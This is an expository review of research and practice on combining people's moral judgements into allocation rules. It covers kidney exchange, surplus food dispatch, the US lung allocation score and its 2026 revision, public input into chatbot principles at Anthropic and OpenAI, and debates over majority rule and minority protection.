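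These results support Conitzer and colleagues' decision to let their rules accept inconsistent ballots. A rule that rejected them would have excluded all of Schwarzinger's students. But accepting these ballots doesn't resolve the inconsistency. If every voter gave the York averages of 0.59, 0.52 and 0.43, the logarithmic rule would tie between every way of absorbing the discrepancy, and the value of a person in the bottom group could be anything from 0.31 to 0.43. Splitting the discrepancy equally gives 0.38. Adding more voters like these wouldn't narrow the range, because they all make the same error, whereas the statistical argument for the rule assumes that errors are independent. And if people do understate large differences, the direct answer of 0.43 is probably the least accurate of the three, yet the rule gives it the same weight as the others.

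Ballots can also be consistent but wrong. If a voter reports the square root of every ratio she believes in, she will report 4, 9 and 36 as 2, 3 and 6, which are still consistent because 2 × 3 = 6.

One remedy is to show people their contradictions before aggregating their answers. Baron and colleagues did this in interviews with 22 people, nearly all of whom were willing to try to make their answers consistent. Inconsistency in their person trade-offs fell by more than half on a logarithmic scale. In a further experiment with 60 students, training in one type of question also made answers to another type more consistent, which suggests that the students had learned something more general than how to adjust three numbers. *Preferences and person trade-offs* questions a stricter practice in the Global Burden of Disease project, where organisers made participants change answers that broke a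 mathematical rule. That rule rests on assumptions about what people value, so enforcing it may replace people's real preferences with answers that merely fit the rule.

Even a consistent person may give different exchange rates when asked different kinds of question. In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), economics students first rated how bad some conditions were and then chose which patients to treat. When choosing, they valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times more than their ratings implied. Whoever runs a vote must therefore decide whether to ask people how bad something is or what to do about it. *When Are Person Tradeoffs Valid?* (2009) sets out the assumptions under which person trade-offs measure what economists want them to measure, and reports an experiment that gave those assumptions only limited support.

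### People who would rather not choose

All these questions require an answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

It is tempting to drop the coin flips, or to count each as half a vote for either patient. Neither reproduces what people do when they have to choose:

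| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Coin allowed, flips split in half | 77.3% | 22.7% |

If the group that had to choose a patient and the group that could flip a coin instead were otherwise alike, about 71% of those who flipped would have picked the more popular patient if forced to choose. They had a leaning but preferred not to act on it. On one pair of patients, the forced group split 54 to 6, which looks like a strong public preference. The group with the coin option split 22 to 5, and another 35 people flipped.

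In a second study, with 132 people in each group, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. A person might flip a coin because the patients seem equally deserving, because both seem very deserving, because neither does, or because each is better in some way. No single explanation fitted everyone. The usual assumption, that people are undecided when two options are nearly equal, fitted best for only 27% of those who ever flipped a coin. The researchers fitted each person's model to just 20 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but people clearly don't always flip a coin because they value the two options equally.

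Some people object to the exchange itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for exchanging something sacred, such as a child's life, for something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's operation or save the hospital a million dollars. They condemned him if he kept the money. They also thought less of him if he saved the child after thinking for a long time than if he did so immediately. When he instead had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

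Answering a survey about lives and money means doing what those participants condemned. Some people will refuse, and some will give a number that doesn't express their principle. Baron and Ubel asked people whether preventing a death should always come before preventing a disability, however few people it helped. Many agreed, yet only 2.6% of numerical answers in that experiment were the lowest possible. Either they didn't quite mean the principle, or a numerical answer was a poor way to express it.

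### Wishes about the whole policy

Tetlock argued earlier that people judge by several core values, which can conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A person has several weighted *priorities*, each of which scores a whole policy, meaning a rule that decides every case. Some priorities can be assessed one case at a time. For example, a policy saves as many people as possible overall if it saves the larger group in each case. Other priorities, such as spreading harm proportionally across groups, depend on all the policy's decisions together.

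Suppose a policy must decide who gets a kidney in two equally common cases. In each, a patient from the north of a region would gain 20 years of life and a patient from the south would gain 15. A voter has two priorities. *Benefit*, with weight 0.4, is the share of kidneys that go to the patient who would gain more. *Proportionality*, with weight 0.6, is minus the sum of the squared gaps between each area's share of refusals and one half, so it is highest when each area bears half the refusals.

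| Case 1 | Case 2 | Benefit | Proportionality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| North | South | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| South | North | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| South | South | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

By her own weights, each area should get one kidney. But when she is asked about case 1 alone, she doesn't know where the policy will send the other kidney. Proportionality favours the south by 0.5 if the other kidney goes north, and the north by 0.5 if it goes south. If she averages the two possibilities, they cancel out, and she answers "north" on benefit alone. She gives the same answer about case 2, so a program that learns from her answers will send every kidney north.

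Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal the most strongly holistic priorities, even to a researcher who suspects that they exist. The Moral Machine, the kidney experiments and the learned models of voters all rely on such comparisons. A researcher could instead ask about whole policies, for instance by showing the voter the four rows of the table, but real policies cover far too many cases to list in full.

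The model also distinguishes two kinds of indecision. It adds up the evidence for each option into a separate score. If the scores are 0.05 and 0, hardly anything is at stake and the person is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If they are 0.45 and 0.40, she has strong reasons on both sides and is in conflict, as she might be if the trolley threatened either her mother or a thousand strangers. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores, which is 0.05 in both cases.

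Letting people say "I can't decide" can reduce the number of questions a researcher needs to ask. Suppose someone can't choose between a patient who would gain ten more years and one with two more dependants. If the two seem equal to her, she values a dependant at about five years. A forced choice would have shown only whether she values a dependant at more or less than five years, and might not have shown even that reliably, because the choice was close. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, reports of indecision substantially sped up learning, even when they didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. But the simulated people followed the researchers' model of indecision. Real participants flipped coins for several reasons, so a program that treats every "can't decide" as a near-tie will get some exchange rates wrong.

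### Language models as respondents

Researchers might hope to replace a human panel with a language model, which can answer questions without fatigue. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 kidney allocation questions that people had already answered. They ran each model through the set 60 times.

The models' choices mostly matched those of the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking, but they matched less well on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependants, while people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models matched people's choices when only dependants differed, but not when age and drinking differed too. A model's choices can therefore match people's on each feature separately but reflect different trade-offs between features, which makes the model a poor substitute for human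 respondents in a survey about those trade-offs.

The models' answers also varied too little. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, while the models' answers differed from their own majority choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. This wouldn't matter for a simple majority vote, but it would distort any method that depends on the size of the split. In a Bradley–Terry model, an 83–17 split puts the two options' scores 1.6 apart, while a 99.8–0.2 split puts them 6 apart, so the same preference would look almost four times as strong. Part of the gap arises because 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people answering once, and one person's answers also vary less than a crowd's.

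The models rarely chose a coin flip when Dickerson and colleagues offered one. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, but the models still did not fully match people's uncertainty. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the researchers needed human answers both to train the models and to find their errors.

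### What the participants did not face

The kidney allocation choices in these experiments were hypothetical. Most participants were members of the public or students, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors and patients might waver more, less or for different reasons. The kidney studies followed people for two weeks at most, while a policy can last for years.

The participants also worked alone, from a short list of features that someone else had chosen. The list in *Moral Change or Noise?* included past violent crimes. Someone who thought a criminal record should not affect medical care could ignore that feature but could not object to its inclusion. Members of a transplant committee can debate the list before they rank anyone, and they hear each other's reasons. Hearing those reasons may matter a good deal if a single conversation changed the minds of four people in 20.

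## Systems built on aggregated judgements

Several groups have built systems, or at least prototypes, that use people's combined judgements to allocate resources. The best-documented ones allocate kidneys, surplus food and lungs. Two AI companies have also asked the public how their chatbots should behave.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but isn't medically compatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps, in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. An algorithm picks the swaps, often using weights that a committee has set to favour some patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to get the weights from the public instead. (They had published a first version in 2018.)

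The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first 100 participants each named four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the instructions had used age as an example. They named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, 53 times as something to consider, other health problems 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three.

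Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's answers.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30, drinks rarely, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| Age 30, drinks rarely, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| Age 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| Age 70, drinks rarely, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
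| Age 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| Age 70, drinks rarely, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
| Age 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

With these scores, the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two. The predicted chance of choosing the first patient over the second is therefore 81% (1 ÷ (1 + 0.236)). Noothigattu and colleagues objected to the project on the grounds that choosing the first patient about four times as often doesn't make saving that patient four times as important, and Freedman and colleagues accept this.

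They also kept the scores from reducing the total number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between solutions that reach that number. The survey had no questions about whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so they had no basis for using the scores to make that choice.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. When the scores were used to break ties, the total stayed the same, but patients of the most favoured kind found a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured kind. The top three kinds in the table gained and the bottom three lost. Nearly all of these changes were among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The other pairs usually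 found a match whatever their scores.

Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, which kept the order of the patients but almost removed the differences between their scores. The results hardly changed. When two solutions differ by a single patient, only the order of the two patients matters. For a system that only breaks ties, the choice of aggregation rule therefore matters little unless the rules order the patients differently. They might well do so for patients whom people rate closely, and people change their answers about those patients most often.

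No exchange has used these scores, and Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using them. They think a real system would need to distinguish more than two ages, give expert advice to the people judging, and take input from patients, donors and surgeons. It isn't obvious what mix of people to ask, since medical training doesn't help anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

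### Sharing out surplus food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens can't sell and sends volunteers to drive it to charities. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 in a day, and 20% of the charities ended up with 70% of the donations. Sending food further could help poorer neighbourhoods but would mean longer drives. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to make this trade-off (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

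Lee and colleagues built 23 models of participants' views: three of staff members, eight of people at recipient organisations, six of volunteers and six of donors. All the participants had volunteered for the study, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers had no contact details for them and relied on charity staff to represent them.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients described by travel time, the number of people served, the neighbourhood's poverty, income and access to fresh food, and recent donations. The researchers had chosen factors that came up often in earlier interviews with the same kinds of people and had reliable data. After 40 to 50 comparisons, a program fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor, and then choose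 whether the fitted model or their own rules should represent them.

Fifteen people got as far as choosing between their handwritten rules and the model learned from their comparisons, and ten chose the learned model. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. But one charity worker kept his own rules even though they matched only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the learned model. He believed policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case choices. One staff member's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her comparisons favoured short journeys because the pairs reminded her of daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons.

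For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible charities, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The models' votes are weighted by role, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. On average, they gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors put donors last or joint last. Lee and colleagues split each group's share equally among its members, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient charity's 3 and each donor's fewer than 2. The system then shows the top twelve charities to a dispatcher, who decides which one gets the donation.

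Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between charities (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
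| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing a charity at random would have given a Gini index of 32 but would not have favoured poorer areas. The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, so this comparison showed no trade-off between the two. That suggests the dispatchers were overloaded and kept choosing familiar charities, and many sensible formulas might have beaten them. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether 23 people's combined weights worked better than one manager's would have. A replay also can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new journeys.

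All the participants said that the organisation's openness made the algorithm seem fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the organisation, some of them because they had seen how hard the choices were. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm fair. The staff also learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than expected. These findings come from interviews with a small group of volunteers, conducted by the researchers who had built the system, and there was no comparison group.

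Lee and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to gain by misreporting, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. This seems too optimistic. A charity's size and neighbourhood barely change, so a small charity in a poor area could help itself in almost every decision by exaggerating the importance of small size and poverty. With 3 votes in 100 it wouldn't gain much, but a group of similar charities could. Lee and colleagues planned to use the system in the field next, so their results don't show how people behave when real donations depend on their models.

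### Choices that nobody offered

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) objects to systems built on individual preferences because people who rank a list of options are accepting that list. Its example is school assignment in San Francisco, where families ranked schools and an algorithm assigned the places. A family could use its ranking to show that it preferred one school to another, but not that it wanted a better school nearby or that none of the schools met its child's needs. The city could then cite the rankings as evidence of participation, even though families had no say in the important decisions.

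Robertson and Salehi still see a use for preferences. They suggest that families could also help decide the order of the priority categories, such as whether children with a sibling at a school come before children who live near it. Asking families to weight the features of schools would not be enough on its own, because somebody has to choose the features first, and Robertson and Salehi want the community to deliberate about that choice.

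The food project partly meets this objection, since the factors came from interviews and people could write their own rules. But it covered only how to divide the donations that arrived. A charity that wanted a delivery van, or a regular supply of meat, could not include that in its model.

Taking part can also change what people want. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design (2023)* includes an interview with a developer of a resource-allocation system whose participants often ended with priorities very different from those they started with. Someone might begin by wanting resources close to home, then see poverty and income among the factors and wonder whether those should count too. It's hard to say whether seeing the list of factors informed these people or steered them.

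### Lungs

The United States has gone furthest in using such weights for real decisions. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, used to sort lung patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle around the donor hospital. On March 9, 2023, it switched to what it calls continuous distribution, in which it adds up each patient's points for several attributes into a composite score and offers each pair of lungs to the patient with the highest score.

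Before choosing the weights, OPTN held a public exercise using the analytic hierarchy process. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. Of the 196 participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, recipients or their relatives. They compared six attributes chosen by OPTN's lung committee, rating them in pairs from 1 to 9, and took eight minutes on average. Because hospital staff were the largest group, Alcorn also calculated weights that counted six groups of participants equally, and the table uses those weights.

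| Attribute | Committee members' own answers | Public exercise | Score from 2023 | Score since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (risk of dying while waiting) | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
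| Short distance and easy placement | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

(Alcorn's table gives 10% for the committee's weight on hard-to-match patients. This must be a misprint for 19%, because the column would otherwise add up to 91%, and the report elsewhere puts the committee's three equity attributes at 54% in total.)

The 2023 score differs from the public exercise by a total of 24 percentage points and from the committee's own answers by 32. Most of the difference comes from survival after transplant. The committee had valued urgency almost three times as highly as survival, while the public exercise and the final score treat the two as roughly equal. This is consistent with the public having influenced the score but doesn't prove it, because the committee used several methods to set the weights, as OPTN had announced in its *Request for Feedback*, and federal law also limited its choices. The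 score gives former organ donors less than half the weight the participants wanted.

Averaging the participants' answers hides a lot of disagreement. On urgency against survival, both patients and hospital staff gave extreme answers in both directions, which averaged out to a mild preference. Most of the public weights are close to 16.7%, which is what each of the six attributes would get if they were weighted equally.

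The survival measure also changed after the vote. Participants had voted on a weight for surviving at least one year after the transplant, and some commented that a year was too short. The final score uses expected survival over five years. The new measure may well be better, but a weight is only meaningful for the scale it multiplies, and nobody had voted on a weight for five-year survival.

### What happened after the lung score changed

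OPTN (2024) compared the year before the new score with the year after. The transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list. The combined rate of deaths and removals for being too sick fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report* found that patients were as likely as before to be alive six months after their transplant. Women remained less likely than men to get a transplant, but their adjusted rate rose from 0.68 to 0.84 times men's in a study of 6,878 candidates, which HealthDay covered in *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men*.

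Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The OPTN/SRTR 2024 annual report on lungs describes significant growth in the supply of donors, and there is no control group because no part of the country kept the old rules. The score also initially left patients with type O blood, who can only accept lungs from type O donors, with poor access to transplants. Their transplant rate rose after OPTN changed their points in September 2023.

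The effect of the exact weights is less clear. Valapour and colleagues simulated several versions of the score before OPTN introduced it, and waiting-list deaths fell by 36% to 47% in all of them. Replacing the old boundaries therefore seems to have affected the number of deaths more than which of these versions was chosen. The weights can still be decisive for individual patients. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy (2024)* gives an example in which a heavier weight on urgency, or a lighter one on distance or childhood, could have put a different patient first.

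### The board overrides the weights

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs were going to patients who were not next on the list. OPTN's board responded on November 20 with an emergency change that raised the weight on distance, the attribute participants had ranked last in 2020, from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the list easier to follow.

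The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, objected that the board had not consulted patients and had overruled its own lung committee, which unanimously opposed the change. They also said the committee's modelling predicted more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The public could comment only after the board had voted. The change took effect on May 7, 2026, and expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

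The new weight is the smaller part of the change. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) also contains a new formula for turning distance into points. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor had about 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points, about seven times as large, although the weight rose only by half. Suppose that lungs from a type O donor could go to either of two patients who are alike except in blood type and distance:

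| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type O blood, 1,000 miles away | 5.0 + 7.2 = 12.2 | 4.7 + 3.8 = 8.5 |
| Type AB blood, 400 miles away | 0 + 8.4 = 8.4 | 0 + 12.8 = 12.8 |

The first patient used to rank first and now ranks second. For two patients at these distances, being hard to match counts for much less than distance, even though the percentages for the two factors are close (14.2% and 15%).

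In comments that OPTN published in June 2026, the directors of lung programmes in California and Washington pointed out the steeper formula and asked OPTN to suspend the change. One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, had opposed it in May but partly changed his mind. He argued that giving more weight to distance might reduce the incentive to keep patients waiting until they are extremely ill, though he thought deaths on the waiting list could rise at first.

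The kidney version has not got this far. OPTN's committees had worked out attributes and rating scales, collected public input and requested a first round of modelling, but OPTN (2025) lists the project as paused since July 2025. It was still on hold at the start of 2026, while the kidney committee worked on placing hard-to-place kidneys more quickly.

### Rules for chatbots

In October 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, published an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. The two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about what an AI should do and cast 38,252 votes, about 38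 each.

Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and it found two. The organisers then favoured statements that had strong support in both. One way to score this is to multiply the groups' shares of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores 0.18, while one supported by 60% of each scores 0.36. Favouring shared support excluded the two statements that came closest to naming a trade-off, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

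The resulting list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own constitution and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. But the votes didn't show how to trade one value off against another. People can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind without saying which matters more when the two conflict. Those priorities depend partly on the training method, in which a model compares two draft replies using a principle drawn at random from the list. A value that appears in four principles therefore comes up four times as often as a value that appears in one, so when the organisers merged similar statements, they also set how much weight each value received.

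Anthropic trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own list. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories. This direct comparison is better evidence than most of the other cases offer, but it measured general quality, not whether the participants preferred the behaviour of the model they had helped to shape. Anthropic didn't release that model, but in 2024 it added a principle about disability from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3. Its staff wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts but without a public vote.

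OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, used public judgements to find faults in an existing document, the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative replies to questions on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec and compared the two sets of rankings, which mostly agreed. Staff drew up proposed changes from the disagreements, rather than using a formula to convert the rankings into rules, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few. One rejected proposal would have let the models write political messages tailored to particular audiences.

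### How much the votes decided

| | Who chose what people compared | What the result controlled | What it was tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | Participants proposed, researchers selected | Ties, in a simulation | Ties broken arbitrarily |
| Food donations | Researchers, from interviews | Suggestions to a dispatcher, in a replay | Past dispatching and random choice |
| Lungs | The lung committee | Nothing directly, but it informed the score | The year before |
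| Anthropic | Participants, with some editing | A research model | A model trained on the company's list |
| OpenAI | The company | Nothing directly, but it informed the document | No alternative |

None of these votes bound the organisation that held it. The two with the most mechanical rules, for kidneys and food, were not used outside research in the published work, and the lung exercise, which affected real patients, was only advisory. Organisations have reasons to keep the final decision. OPTN has to comply with federal law, and a food dispatcher may know that a charity's freezer has broken. But without a binding vote, the evidence can't show what would happen if a public body had to follow a result it disliked.

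Participants had most control over what was judged in the kidney and Anthropic projects, where they supplied the attributes or statements, but somebody else then shortened the list. Eighteen people wanted the kidney policy to consider dependants and five wanted it not to, yet dependants were not among the final three attributes. In the lung consultation, some people asked for waiting time and poor patients' access to care to be considered, but neither became an attribute in the score.

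Most of the tests compared a new system with an old one that differed in much more than its weights. The dispatchers had no ranking software, and the old lung rules had hard boundaries. To find out whether asking people improves the weights, an organisation would have to run the same system with the public's weights and with another set, such as a committee's. Anthropic did this for its principles. For lungs, the committee's answers and the public's were both available in 2020, and a simulation could have estimated how many patients would survive under each.

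## Arguments over majority opinion and the protection of minorities

None of the organisations that collected people's judgements had promised to follow them. Whether they should have promised this is a moral question about how much survey answers should count, so further surveys can't answer it.

### The case for counting opinions

Supporters of aggregating judgements argue that someone has to choose how many bags of trash are equivalent to a gallon of gasoline, because no moral theory is widely accepted and none yields a number. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) applies this point to AI. It argues that a few people currently make most of the important choices in building AI systems, and that everyone affected should have a say, including over how much weight each group gets. Supporters add that outsiders can inspect a stated rule, and that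 combining many answers may cancel individual errors. Conitzer and colleagues used the second argument to justify distance-based rules as estimates of a true value.

Some of these points are weak reasons for a vote. The need for a number doesn't determine who should choose it. A committee can also publish its weights, so openness is a reason to publish the rule, whoever writes it. Errors cancel out only if the question has a correct answer and people don't all make the same mistake. These objections don't apply to the argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

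Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls that claim the procedural justification. Seth Baum, of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), points out that it is in tension with the appeal to wise crowds. Saying that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and the procedural justification was supposed to make such a standard unnecessary. Baum also describes designers who favour a vote because they would rather not think about ethics themselves.

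### Opinion and justification

One objection to voting is that a majority can be wrong. Most Moral Machine users spared executives over homeless people, but few would say that the majority's preference made this choice right. Defenders of voting have three replies, which lead to different policies.

They can say that a vote is a fair procedure. The losers then have a reason to accept the result even if they think it mistaken, since their ballots counted as much as anyone's. This reply requires that the people affected were the ones who voted. It does little for a kidney policy based on the answers of paid online workers, few of whom will ever need a kidney. Nor does a vote free the losers from living under a rule they reject. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider the argument that democratic control prevents illegitimate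 coercion, and find significant difficulties with it. (This is Kevin Baum, a different author from Seth Baum.)

A second reply treats votes as evidence about what is right, which is only as good as the voters' information and judgement. If 60% of people want heavy drinkers to get lower priority for kidneys, and most of them hold a false belief about how long drinkers survive after a transplant, their votes should count for less. This view may also justify giving experts more votes, which a defender of fair procedure would reject.

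The remaining reply is that public opinion should be one input among several. Steingrüber and Baum lean this way and suggest that experts and the public share the task, with safeguards against any company monopolising AI. The lung score came about in roughly this way. A committee could accept the public's view on drinkers, limit its effect or reject it. This guards against bad majorities, but it gives the final choice to whoever weighs the inputs, which critics of expert control wanted to avoid.

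### Who counts, how to ask and how to combine

Baum's main argument is that society has no single, pre-existing view. A designer must first choose who has *standing* (whose views count), how to *measure* those views and how to *aggregate* them. Someone must make these choices before a vote can begin, so they can't be settled by that vote. For example, when American women first got the vote, the people who voted to give them standing were men.

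One of Baum's examples is the speed of a self-driving car. Driving fast is good for the riders, while driving efficiently is better for almost everyone else. He cites a test in which a car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fast setting saves 10 minutes on a trip and burns an extra gallon of fuel. The car should then drive fast if the gallon is worth less than the 10 minutes.

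| Whose answers, and how combined | Minutes per gallon | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three riders, judged by how they drive; median | 2, 4, 30 | 4 | Fast |
| The same, plus two people who live by the road | 2, 4, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | Efficient |
| The riders, asked how they ought to drive; median | 2, 15, 30 | 15 | Efficient |
| The riders, judged by how they drive; average | 2, 4, 30 | 12 | Efficient |

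Each row after the first changes one of the three choices, and each change reverses the outcome. The rider who goes from 4 to 15 resembles Baum's environmentalist who drives fast. Either her driving or her answer to a questionnaire could reasonably be taken as her real view.

Some writers would use neither, and would instead count the views people would hold after long reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves moral views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong.

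People who don't exist yet can't fill in a questionnaire, although emissions from today's cars will affect them. Someone could vote on their behalf. But if every future person gets a ballot, these proxies will vastly outnumber the living, and whoever fills them in will choose the median. If all future people share one ballot, it will hardly ever matter. (Baum notes a similar problem with AI systems, which could outvote everybody if each copy had a vote.)

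A designer could instead rely on living voters to care about the future, but how much they seem to care depends on how researchers measure it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found yearly discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm 50 years away counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today. At 5% it counts for less than a tenth as much, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing.

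Animals raise the same difficulty. Baum imagines robots running a livestock farm. If they learn their values only from the farm's managers, they may treat the animals worse than human farmhands do. If the animals have standing too, the robots may find gentler methods or, in the extreme case, conclude that they should set the animals free. But animals can't answer surveys, and researchers who watch their behaviour or scan their brains must still guess what they value.

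Someone who wants a particular result could make these choices to favor it. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that manipulators could even change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or genocide.

Baum concludes that voting reduces how far designers impose their own views but doesn't eliminate the problem, and that whether future people count may matter more than whether there is a vote. He is right that designers can't avoid moral choices. But choosing the voters is different from choosing the number, and the designer's choices don't always affect the result. They do in the table because the answers fall on both sides of 10. If everyone had said 20 or more, the car would have driven efficiently in every row. A designer can calculate the result under several defensible choices and publish them all. If the results agree, the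 complaint that designers are imposing their own views is much weaker.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reach a similar view from moral theory. Their example is a program deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked, injured child. Censoring it protects children's dignity but hides a historical document. Leaving it up keeps the document visible and respects its public-domain status, but fails to protect children's dignity. If the program permits any option with at least two points in its favour, it must leave the photograph up. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Asking the public which option it prefers doesn't remove this problem, because each voter has to weigh the same considerations, usually without showing how. Without rejecting voting,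 Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them and be willing to revise them.

### What averaging does to a minority

Even if every adult votes honestly, one group may lose nearly every time. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this danger in a system for self-driving cars, built by Noothigattu and colleagues, that averages everyone's weights.

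Feffer and colleagues model two groups. The members of each group all share the same weights. The two groups' lists of weights have the same geometric length, so neither group counts for more by having larger numbers. The differences between the two options in a case are equally likely to point in any direction. The researchers then ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

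Suppose 70 voters care only about how many people the car saves, and 30 care only about how young they are. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for youth. When the groups disagree, the minority wins only if its preferred option's lead on youth is more than 7/3 times the other option's lead on numbers. The minority wins 26% of these disputes, less than its 30% share of the voters.

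The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Their disagreement is measured by the angle between their weights, which is 0° if the groups agree on everything, 90° in the example and 180° if their views are exact opposites.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

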